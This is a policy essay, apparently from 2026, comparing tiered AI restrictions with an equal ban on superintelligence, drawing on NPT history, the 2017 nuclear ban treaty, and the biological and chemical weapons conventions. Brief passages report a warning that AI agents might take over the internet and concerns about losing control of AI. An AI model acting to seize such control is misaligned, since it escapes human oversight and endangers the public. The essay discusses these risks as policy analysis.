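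Britain and France may have different interests. Britain could hope that its alliance with Washington and the presence of Google DeepMind in London would earn it a place in an American-led upper tier. France has less reason to expect one. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in the Brookings podcast that Europeans at the Munich Security Conference were very anxious about relying on American AI companies, because Washington could one day cut off their access. A treaty that reserved the frontier for the United States and China would make that dependence permanent.

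### Amodei's call to slow down and stay ahead

Some of the strongest calls for restraint come from inside the leading American companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. He said progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. According to KPBS, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

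But Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". He therefore asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and stop Chinese companies from copying American models without permission. He also accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

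Amodei is asking China to help slow the race while the United States makes sure that China can't win it, and these aims are hard to combine. Even if both countries slowed down equally, the American lead, measured in months, would grow, and tighter chip controls would lengthen it further.

Both governments reacted badly, Beijing because it saw a plan to keep China behind and Trump because he feared one that would let China get ahead. The state-run Global Times said the essay was full of "containment provisions" and called it a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering". Trump described calls for his administration to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. These reactions are some of the best evidence that relative position matters to both governments, since each judged a proposal to reduce a shared danger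 by how it would affect the gap between them.

It is weaker evidence about an equal ban. Amodei wasn't proposing one, and Trump was objecting to a slowdown that China might not join.

### A proposed ban in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses humans in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

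The bill calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But it would ban development in the United States by domestic law, whether or not China does the same. Its sponsors are therefore asking their country to accept more than an equal treaty would require. Several employees of leading AI companies support them. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe, reports Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

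Both versions of the bill went to committee in a Republican-majority Congress. In November, Democrats won the House and the Senate. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

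The election doesn't prove that voters want a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that much of the public anger at data centres is about electricity bills, noise and pollution. Trump could veto the bill. But the bill shows that a leading state's policy can change with its politicians, even if its lead stays the same.

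### Other reasons to resist limits

A government might oppose restrictions on AI for reasons that have little to do with its position relative to a rival, most obviously money. A government concerned mainly with money would dislike limits on its companies even if they bound China just as tightly, and it would want to sell chips to China. A government concerned mainly with its position relative to China would worry less about limits that hurt China more than itself, and it would be very reluctant to sell China chips.

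A commercial motive explains the H200 licences better. Each chip would add to China's computing power, the area where the American lead is largest. Trump's condition that regulation mustn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value" also concerns the cost to America and doesn't mention what China would lose. But relative gains could also explain the sales. If Chinese companies depended on Nvidia, Huawei would have fewer customers and China's chip industry might grow more slowly. Beijing has avoided the H200 for the sake of that industry, so it may well see the offer this way.

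Commercial motives explain the chip controls themselves poorly. Two administrations have given up Chinese sales of the best American chips, and under the November rule, foreign data centres that buy from American companies risk losing Chinese customers. Commercial motives could explain why Washington left the rental route open for so long, though fear of losing rare earths could also explain some of the delay.

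Leaders may also not believe in the danger. If this were the whole explanation, alarming new systems should change their behaviour. Mythos did so to some extent. Within weeks, the White House, which had shown little interest in talks with China, began looking for a communication channel. But the change went no further than talking and sharing information. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

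People who hold that view clearly believe AI will be powerful, but they may doubt that its makers could lose control of it. In the two-state model of racing and pausing, a government with these beliefs would race. Disbelief in the danger and concern about relative gains therefore reinforce each other. A government that came to fear losing control could change its mind about a ban without becoming any less competitive.

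The phrase "globalist regulation" points to another possible reason, a dislike of international bodies. This would explain why Trump could reject global rules and still promise, within days, to work on moderate ones with Xi. A government with this attitude might accept a direct bargain with China but refuse the same terms from a United Nations agency. However, the administration has also used Executive Order 14409 to rule out mandatory licensing of new models at home, where no foreign body is involved. Commercial interests and the race with China explain that decision better.

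Edelman thinks the race with China is partly a justification American leaders give for policies they chose for other reasons, because competition with a foreign power is popular. If so, Bessent and Trump may care less about the gap with China than they claim. Finding out would require offering Washington a limit that bound China equally and that American inspectors could check. A government worried only about falling behind would want to know how well the inspections worked, while one protecting its companies' profits would refuse even if they worked well.

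## What the five recognized nuclear powers did under the NPT

Governments have already faced a choice between tiered restrictions and an equal ban over nuclear weapons. The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and all five eventually joined it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that forbids nuclear weapons to every party, and all five refused to sign. These decisions are weaker evidence than they may seem that leading states prefer tiers, because the five already had nuclear weapons when they made both decisions and already belonged to the NPT when they rejected the equal ban.

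### How the exemption arose

Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* traces the treaty back to September 1958, when Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading while countries worked towards a wider peace. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them at the time. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and American officials expected many others to follow. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a document in which US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. He thought the cost might then fall to between a half and a fifth of what it had been, putting the bomb within reach of many more countries.

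The United States presented a draft treaty in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own a month later. Both governments assumed that the existing nuclear powers would keep their weapons, but they disagreed about West Germany. The United States was considering a joint NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and some West German crew members, which its draft would have allowed and the Soviet draft would have forbidden. The talks made little progress until the United States dropped the fleet plan in late 1966, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical texts.

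The NPT separated the tiers by whether a country had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This included China, the latest country to test, and excluded those still working on a bomb. India, which tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its option to build nuclear weapons. The date also let the drafters avoid explaining why these five countries deserved nuclear weapons and others didn't.

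### What the other countries asked for

In 1965, the General Assembly asked for an "acceptable balance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. The August 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and the non-aligned countries at the Geneva talks, including India, Mexico, Brazil and Sweden, thought this fell far short. Mexico proposed a binding duty to negotiate disarmament, which the superpowers added in January 1968 as Article VI. They also strengthened Article IV, so that countries with advanced nuclear industries would have to help others develop peaceful nuclear energy. But they refused to commit to specific steps, such as a full test ban or an end to the production of bomb material.

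Many governments still found the treaty unfair. Hunt reports that Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Alfonso García Robles, told the UN in May 1968 that Latin America's own nuclear treaty was "far superior" because it didn't discriminate between its members. India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said that his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid" but would not accept one in its economic development. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, called the plan "a new type of colonialism".

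Most countries supported the treaty anyway. Hunt points out that most of the 124 countries then in the UN had no prospect of making a bomb, so they gave up little and could hope that the treaty would stop stronger neighbours from getting one. The United States still promised to defend its allies. Countries such as Japan and West Germany could build advanced nuclear industries under inspection, which would leave them fairly close to a weapon if they ever changed their minds. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions.

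The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the treaty's main purpose. In the UN debate, the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said the treaty aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promote peaceful nuclear energy and encourage disarmament. According to Hunt, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, said the same afternoon that its main purpose was to close every route to acquiring nuclear weapons. On Kuznetsov's reading, the five nuclear powers could meet their main obligation without dismantling any weapons.

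France and China stayed out of the treaty for more than two decades. France said in 1968 that it wouldn't sign but would behave as if it had, while China went on denouncing the treaty. Neither lost its place in the upper tier by refusing, because the treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state only by when it had tested. Both joined in 1992. China had long campaigned against nuclear privilege but accepted it when joining suited it, which is a reason for caution about Beijing's present objections to an American "monopoly" in AI.

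### The superpowers as partners

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, ask how the United States and the Soviet Union came to run the treaty together while threatening each other with annihilation. They argue that the regime works only as a combination of a cartel, which the superpowers imposed on everyone else, and a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Other scholars had described the NPT as one or the other.

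Their argument starts with countries that would rather have no nuclear weapons than live in a world where everyone has them. These countries will forgo nuclear weapons if their rivals do. A few governments want them whatever others do, and if they get them, their neighbours will reconsider. The superpowers therefore have to coerce these few, which is feasible only because most countries comply without coercion. Each superpower also has to know that the other will do the same. Otherwise one could harm itself by punishing an ally while the other armed its own allies.

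The superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting some of its allies have the bomb. Coe and Vaynman think France and China changed this. Both became much harder for their superpower patrons to manage once they had nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow concluded that proliferation to allies was also a threat.

Coe and Vaynman use archives from the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. According to the reviews in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Coe and Vaynman show that the two superpowers reached understandings in private, pressed reluctant countries to join, and declined to reassure or help countries that were seeking the bomb. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

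In 1977, for example, a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and the United States and several of its allies pressed South Africa not to test. Washington also coerced or persuaded friendly countries to abandon their nuclear programmes, and Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among them.

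The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, thinks that Coe and Vaynman have the causes in the wrong order. While only the United States could strike its rival with confidence, it could share nuclear weapons with NATO allies without much danger to itself. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, any ally with a say over nuclear weapons might start a war that destroyed the United States. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger obvious. On Nuti's account, mutual vulnerability forced the superpowers to stabilize their relationship, and the NPT was one result.

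Nuti also doubts that trouble with China mattered much to Moscow, whose main concern was Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb wouldn't cause serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany was already committed to the treaty, and Moscow didn't criticize India. Nuti finds a similar pattern in American policy. Both superpowers enforced the rules strictly when it suited their wider strategy, and otherwise often didn't enforce them.

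These two explanations suggest different conditions for a US-China deal to restrict everyone else's AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, each government would first have to see its own friends' advanced AI as a threat. That seems some way off for Washington, which is signing technology agreements with its allies. If Nuti is right, the US and China would have to feel equally exposed to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar view from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a multilateral AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean. Hatz also discusses Hendrycks and colleagues, who think mutual vulnerability may come sooner, because each power could sabotage the other's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence alone.

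States can work together to stop a technology from spreading without restraining themselves. The world had about 40,000 nuclear warheads when the superpowers finished the NPT in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. Almost all of the increase was Soviet, and the treaty did nothing to stop it. An AI agreement modelled on the NPT could therefore fully restrain the states in its lower tier while the two leading powers raced for another 18 years, far longer than most people expect a race to superintelligence to take.

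### The disarmament promise

Article VI requires negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would abolish most armed forces. The five could argue that they had promised only to negotiate, and that nuclear disarmament was tied to the much more distant goal of general disarmament.

The other parties had some leverage at first. The superpowers had wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy and other countries objected, so the final text required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority how long the treaty would continue. When the conference met in 1995, Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries wanted to extend the treaty for 25 years at a time. Under that plan, the parties would have decided again in 2020, knowing which promises had been kept.

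The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, and the United States campaigned hard for it. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War strengthened American nonproliferation policy, because countries that resisted it could no longer play one superpower off against the other. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the parties adopted principles that included finishing a comprehensive test ban by 1996, negotiating an end to the production of fissile material for weapons and making "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals.

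It is hard to say how much leverage the non-nuclear states gave up by agreeing in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely. Letting it expire would have hurt many of them more than it hurt the five, since their neighbours could then have built bombs. A threat to let it expire was therefore believable only if enough of them were angry enough to carry it out anyway. Still, without the indefinite extension, the five would have had to keep asking for renewal.

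A year later, the International Court of Justice gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on whether using them could ever be lawful, and the court left open the case of a state fighting for its survival. But they unanimously found that governments have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, so talks alone were not enough. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, later sued Britain, India and Pakistan over their failure to disarm. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so it never ruled on whether any of the three had broken its obligations.

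The five made more detailed promises at the treaty's five-yearly review conferences. In 2000, they gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and accepted a list of 13 practical steps. In 2010 they joined a consensus on a 64-point action plan. Several of the main commitments had fared badly by the end of 2026:

| Promised | Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Finish a comprehensive test ban by 1996 | States signed it in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it, China hasn't ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification. |
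| 1995 | Negotiate an end to producing fissile material for weapons | No treaty exists. |
| 2000 | Preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States left it in 2002. |
| 2000 | Eliminate nuclear arsenals, with no deadline | None of the five has done so. |
| 2010 | Reduce all types of nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia dismantled old warheads. China more than doubled its arsenal. |

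The record on warhead numbers is better. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, about 83% below the 1980s peak, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. But most of the fall came after the Cold War ended, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and decisions each made alone, and the non-nuclear states had little to do with it. The warheads removed were mostly surplus, since each side could still destroy the other many times over. The reductions show that rivals can give up a great deal when they do it together and keep what they think they need.

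The trend may now be reversing. The number of warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces rose from 3,912 to 4,012 in the year to January 2026. LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) gives SIPRI's estimates as 5,420 warheads for Russia, 5,042 for the United States, 620 for China and 225 for Britain. Russia has increased its deployed weapons for four years in a row. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 and stopped publishing how many warheads it deploys. Reports of SIPRI's survey differ on whether the French arsenal grew. Future changes will be harder to track because President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would build more warheads and no longer disclose the total, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

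### How the five answered an equal ban

A group of non-nuclear states, frustrated with Article VI, drafted an equal ban. In October 2016, a UN committee voted 123 to 38 to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. None of the five attended the talks. On the opening day, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with colleagues from Britain, France and other allied countries and asked whether anyone believed North Korea would accept a ban.

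The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, applies the same prohibitions to every party. Parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its weapons, or join first and destroy them by a deadline. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of them nuclear-armed.

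The American, British and French ambassadors to the UN responded the same day by saying that their countries "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They said that a ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which in their view had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. They also argued that the treaty did not address the security concerns that made deterrence necessary, offered no solution to North Korea's weapons programme, and would not eliminate a single weapon.

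China and Russia joined them in a statement in October 2018. The five said that the ban contradicted the NPT and could undermine it, because some countries might treat the two treaties as alternatives. They favoured gradual disarmament that took account of international security. They also rejected any suggestion that the ban could become binding on them through customary law, the unwritten rules that can bind states that never signed a treaty.

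China's signature is the most revealing because Beijing had called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964. Its arsenal was also much smaller than that of the United States or Russia, so by the reasoning about leaders and followers, it had the most to gain of the three from a ban that brought everyone down to zero. It still refused the only such treaty on offer. General endorsements of prohibition, including the Chinese and Western statements about keeping AI under human control, are therefore poor evidence that a government would sign a treaty imposing it.

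The refusal of all five to join the 2017 treaty is good evidence that leading states prefer tiers to an equal ban. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would reject an equal ban if they had no tiered deal to fall back on. Outside the 2017 treaty, the five still had the NPT, which recognized their weapons and kept most other countries from building any. In the terms of the earlier comparison, they showed that T is greater than B, but N, a world with no nuclear treaty at all, wasn't one of their options.

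None of the five turned down a ban that its rivals were ready to accept. The nuclear ban treaty could enter into force without any nuclear-armed state, so a government that joined early would have disarmed while its opponents kept their arsenals. Even a government that wanted a world without nuclear weapons had a good reason to stay out. An equal ban on superintelligence would avoid this problem if it bound the United States and China from the first day. But the five nuclear powers could have offered to disarm together under inspection, and they didn't. In the following years, four of them planned larger arsenals or higher limits on their size, while the United States prepared to field new weapons.

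### The 2026 review conference and the end of New START

The five have kept their exemption, but the treaty that provides it is in trouble. The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail after those of 2015 and 2022. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, withdrew an eight-page draft because he saw that it lacked consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

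An important obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran and some other states complained that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked sites under international safeguards in a lower-tier state. The United States and many other governments were concerned about Iran's failure to comply with those safeguards. A similar quarrel could easily arise over AI if the upper tier claimed the right to destroy suspicious data centres elsewhere.

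Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, because a single one caused the deadlock in each of the last three. Chernenko (2026), in *«Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия»*, interviewed the head of the Russian delegation, who blamed the failure on Israel, the United States and political disagreements. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes it to differences over disarmament. These accounts are more compatible than they might seem, because negotiators had already weakened the disarmament text in search of a compromise, so Iran was the last of several problems.

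One sentence they removed called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without a binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports that the two sides informally agreed to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked.

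Russia and the United States did not agree on a replacement in those six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Russia offered to keep the main limits in place, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that by August the two governments were not discussing the subject. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. He says all three powers want to upgrade their forces, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

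In October the Kremlin said that any future talks must take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet. Each side therefore wants limits to cover the other's partners or potential partners. China has long refused to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller. A freeze at January 2026 numbers would leave it with about an eighth as many warheads as America. Salib expects China to take much the same position on AI and reject any deal that kept it permanently behind.

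The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The article mentions no new limits. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said almost the same thing about nuclear war in 1985, shortly before the largest nuclear reductions in history, so the statement can precede real disarmament, but it doesn't cause it.

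Six months after the review conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over all three parts of the 1968 bargain: disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. According to the Quincy Institute, the partnership behind the treaty has also broken down, and Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. A tiered arrangement depends on the leading powers cooperating to control other states, so it becomes harder to maintain when those powers fall out.

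### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa did give up its own nuclear weapons, six bombs it had built in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. Both superpowers opposed the programme. According to the reviews in *Article Review Forum 68*, Washington failed to prevent it and settled for persuading South Africa not to test a bomb or reveal that it had any. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from the Asterisk essay, dates the dismantling to that year, though technicians didn't finish until 1991. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and in 1993 de Klerk publicly disclosed that it had built and dismantled the bombs.

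South Africa's bombs had lost most of their purpose, because it had feared a Soviet-backed attack from the north, and now Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Giving up the weapons could also help end the country's isolation. Many people suspect that the white minority government didn't want to leave them to its post-apartheid successor.

The NPT also reserved its upper tier for states that had tested a bomb before 1967. South Africa hadn't, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state and couldn't negotiate to keep a few weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan faced the same rule after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they handed over the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic help and security assurances. Russia's later invasions of Ukraine have made that bargain look much worse.

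South Africa shows that a government can give up a weapon it already has, and in 2019 it ratified the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But it wasn't a leading nuclear power, and its neighbours had no bombs. A leading AI state would be closer to South Africa's position if it stopped believing that its lead made it safer and saw real benefits in giving up that lead. None of the five recognized nuclear powers has changed its view of nuclear weapons in this way, and all five governments still describe them as essential to their security.

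### How well the nuclear case fits superintelligence

The five refused to give up weapons they already had. Their armed forces had planned around nuclear weapons for decades, and American allies had stayed non-nuclear partly because they relied on American ones. People generally fight harder to keep what they own than to get something new, and governments probably do too. There is no superintelligence to dismantle yet, so a ban would only require the United States and China to stop pursuing it.

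Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, all on McNamara's list, could have tried to build a bomb, but each gave up the option before it had one. This suggests that renouncing a weapon in advance is much easier than giving it up later. But these countries weren't leading the race, and most of them had a nuclear-armed ally that protected them or pressed them hard to hold back. The United States has no stronger ally that could protect it if China broke a ban. No country in the nuclear record led the race and stopped before it had the weapon.

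The argument from deterrence doesn't apply easily to superintelligence either. A nuclear weapon can protect its owner without being used, and the five gave this as their main reason for keeping theirs. A superintelligence that its builders couldn't control would protect nobody. One that they could control might deter a rival, but if an equal ban held, the rival would have no superintelligence to deter. A government could still want its own in case others cheated, so the strength of the argument depends on how well inspections could detect cheating.

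Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote the AI Frontiers article against using nuclear nonproliferation as a model, have two further objections, mainly to tiers. They call the NPT system essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can make. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI developers need chips, which companies can smuggle and other countries may eventually learn to produce. Better methods can also make up for fewer chips, and anyone can copy a trained model. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, the leaders couldn't keep others in the lower tier for long.

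This objection is stronger over decades than over the next few years, while China's output of AI chips is still small. It also applies to an equal ban, which would have to control the same chips. But a country in the lower tier has more reason to evade the controls than it would under an equal ban, because it can see the leaders using what it has given up.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. The NPT's drafters could separate the bomb from the reactor, at least on paper, and offer access to reactors in exchange for giving up the bomb. Trivedi was willing to consider that trade as long as economic development remained permitted. In AI, the same model may run factories and help plan attacks, so a lower tier would look to many countries like the economic apartheid he rejected. A rule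 that reserved only superintelligence for the leaders and shared everything below it would be easier to accept. Even then, the leaders might gain such a large economic advantage that the shared technology would seem trivial.

Hatz defends a more limited use of the analogy. Many of the works in the review use nuclear history to identify what probably won't work for AI, and the differences between the technologies can help with that. Boudreaux and colleagues, for instance, conclude from the Baruch Plan of 1946 that a country will not accept a proposal that locks in a rival's technological advantage. Hatz also notes that plans for a club of advanced states risk dividing the world, as critics have long said the nuclear regime does.

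In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence could help many more people make weapons of mass destruction, even though it wouldn't overturn nuclear deterrence between the great powers. The United States and China could then have as strong a reason to keep advanced AI from others as the United States and the Soviet Union had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They could do this through tiered restrictions, without restraining each other.

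The timing of a treaty matters a great deal because a ban now would require the United States and China to give up only a plan to build superintelligence. If they negotiate only after one of them has a superintelligence it believes it can control, that country will be in much the same position as the five nuclear powers were in 1968, with an existing capability to protect and an obvious cutoff date for barring others from acquiring it.

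## Equal weapons bans that leading powers accepted

Leading powers have given up weapons on equal terms several times. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined a worldwide ban on biological weapons, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles. The United States and Russia later joined a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. These agreements covered weapons that the strongest members could do without, and some protected an advantage those members had elsewhere. The five recognized nuclear powers consider nuclear weapons essential, and they rejected the 2017 ban on them.

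### Biological weapons

The American biological weapons programme was almost 30 years old when President Richard Nixon ended it in November 1969. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 2001) describes its scale. By the end of the Second World War, its centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland had about 250 buildings and 3,400 staff. In the 1950s the military developed a cluster bomb that held 536 small anthrax bombs, for possible use against Soviet cities. To estimate how many cluster bombs it would need, the military secretly released non-infectious aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg.

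Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, visited Fort Detrick in 1963. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that a colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and explained that the spores would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, because the United States should want strategic weapons to be "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". It could already destroy any city on earth, so anthrax added little to its power, but a poor country with anthrax could threaten the United States for the first time. The American programme was also doing the difficult research for other states, which could copy the results fairly easily.

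This is a relative-gains argument for an equal ban. In Grieco's account, a state turns down a deal because its rival would gain more from it. Here the rivals would have gained more without a deal, and banning the cheap weapon helped the few states that owned the expensive one.

Other parts of the government reached a similar conclusion. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified documents, shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected public criticism. The president's science advisers recommended destroying the stockpile. By November, Laird wanted to keep only defensive research and protection against technological surprise, and State Department officials advised the Secretary of State to support him.

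Nixon renounced biological weapons completely, because his government thought they added little. On the same day, he promised only not to use chemical weapons first, and he kept a stockpile of them to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. His formal decision, Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told officials to stop using a single term for chemical and biological warfare.

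Politics mattered too. Wampler notes that the Vietnam War had increased criticism of the programme and that Nixon wanted to be seen as a peacemaker. A few months later, Nixon had to decide whether the ban also covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. Meselson wrote a paper opposing this, which included a newspaper's remark that the president could hardly renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Nixon banned toxins however they were made. According to Meselson, National Security Advisor Henry Kissinger later told him that the section on the president's credibility was the only part of the paper that mattered to Nixon.

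The treaty came afterwards. In his announcement, Nixon (1969) supported the aims of a British draft convention but wanted to ensure it included "necessary safeguards". According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Moscow opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with Washington. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains that every party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep such weapons, and to destroy any it has or convert them to peaceful use. The treaty has no upper tier of states exempt from these rules, and it has no inspectors.

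The Soviet Union broke the convention on an enormous scale. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Moscow decided to set up a large new programme, based on the latest biotechnology, at about the time Nixon was closing the American one. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. Western governments learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

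Meselson reports that officials of the former Soviet programme later said Moscow had believed the American renunciation was a hoax. The United States had encouraged this belief. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested there was a secret US programme. In 1975, Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. An inspection system might have exposed the Soviet programme, and it might also have convinced Moscow that the American one had really ended.

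The United States could accept the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons regardless of what other states did. The convention is therefore poor evidence that a leading state would accept an unverified ban on something it valued. The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades, but this did not overturn the military balance because the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

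### Chemical weapons

The United States took almost 21 more years to sign an equal ban on chemical weapons. By then, these weapons had lost much of their value to a modern army. Masks and protective suits reduce casualties among trained soldiers, gas drifts with the wind, and an attacker has to fight through the area it has contaminated. Chemical weapons do far more harm to people without protection, such as the Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians whom Iraq attacked in the 1980s. Governments that had better weapons grew more worried about chemical weapons spreading to countries like Iraq.

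Even so, Washington first asked for a tiered ban. In September 1989, President George H. W. Bush told the United Nations that the United States would destroy 98% of its chemical weapons within eight years of a treaty entering into force if the Soviet Union joined. It would keep the last 2% until every country capable of making chemical weapons had signed. Many governments objected that this would discriminate against states without such weapons. In May 1991, Bush dropped the demand and promised to give up even the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty was in force. A few months earlier, an American-led coalition had defeated Iraq, which had a large chemical arsenal, without using chemical weapons itself.

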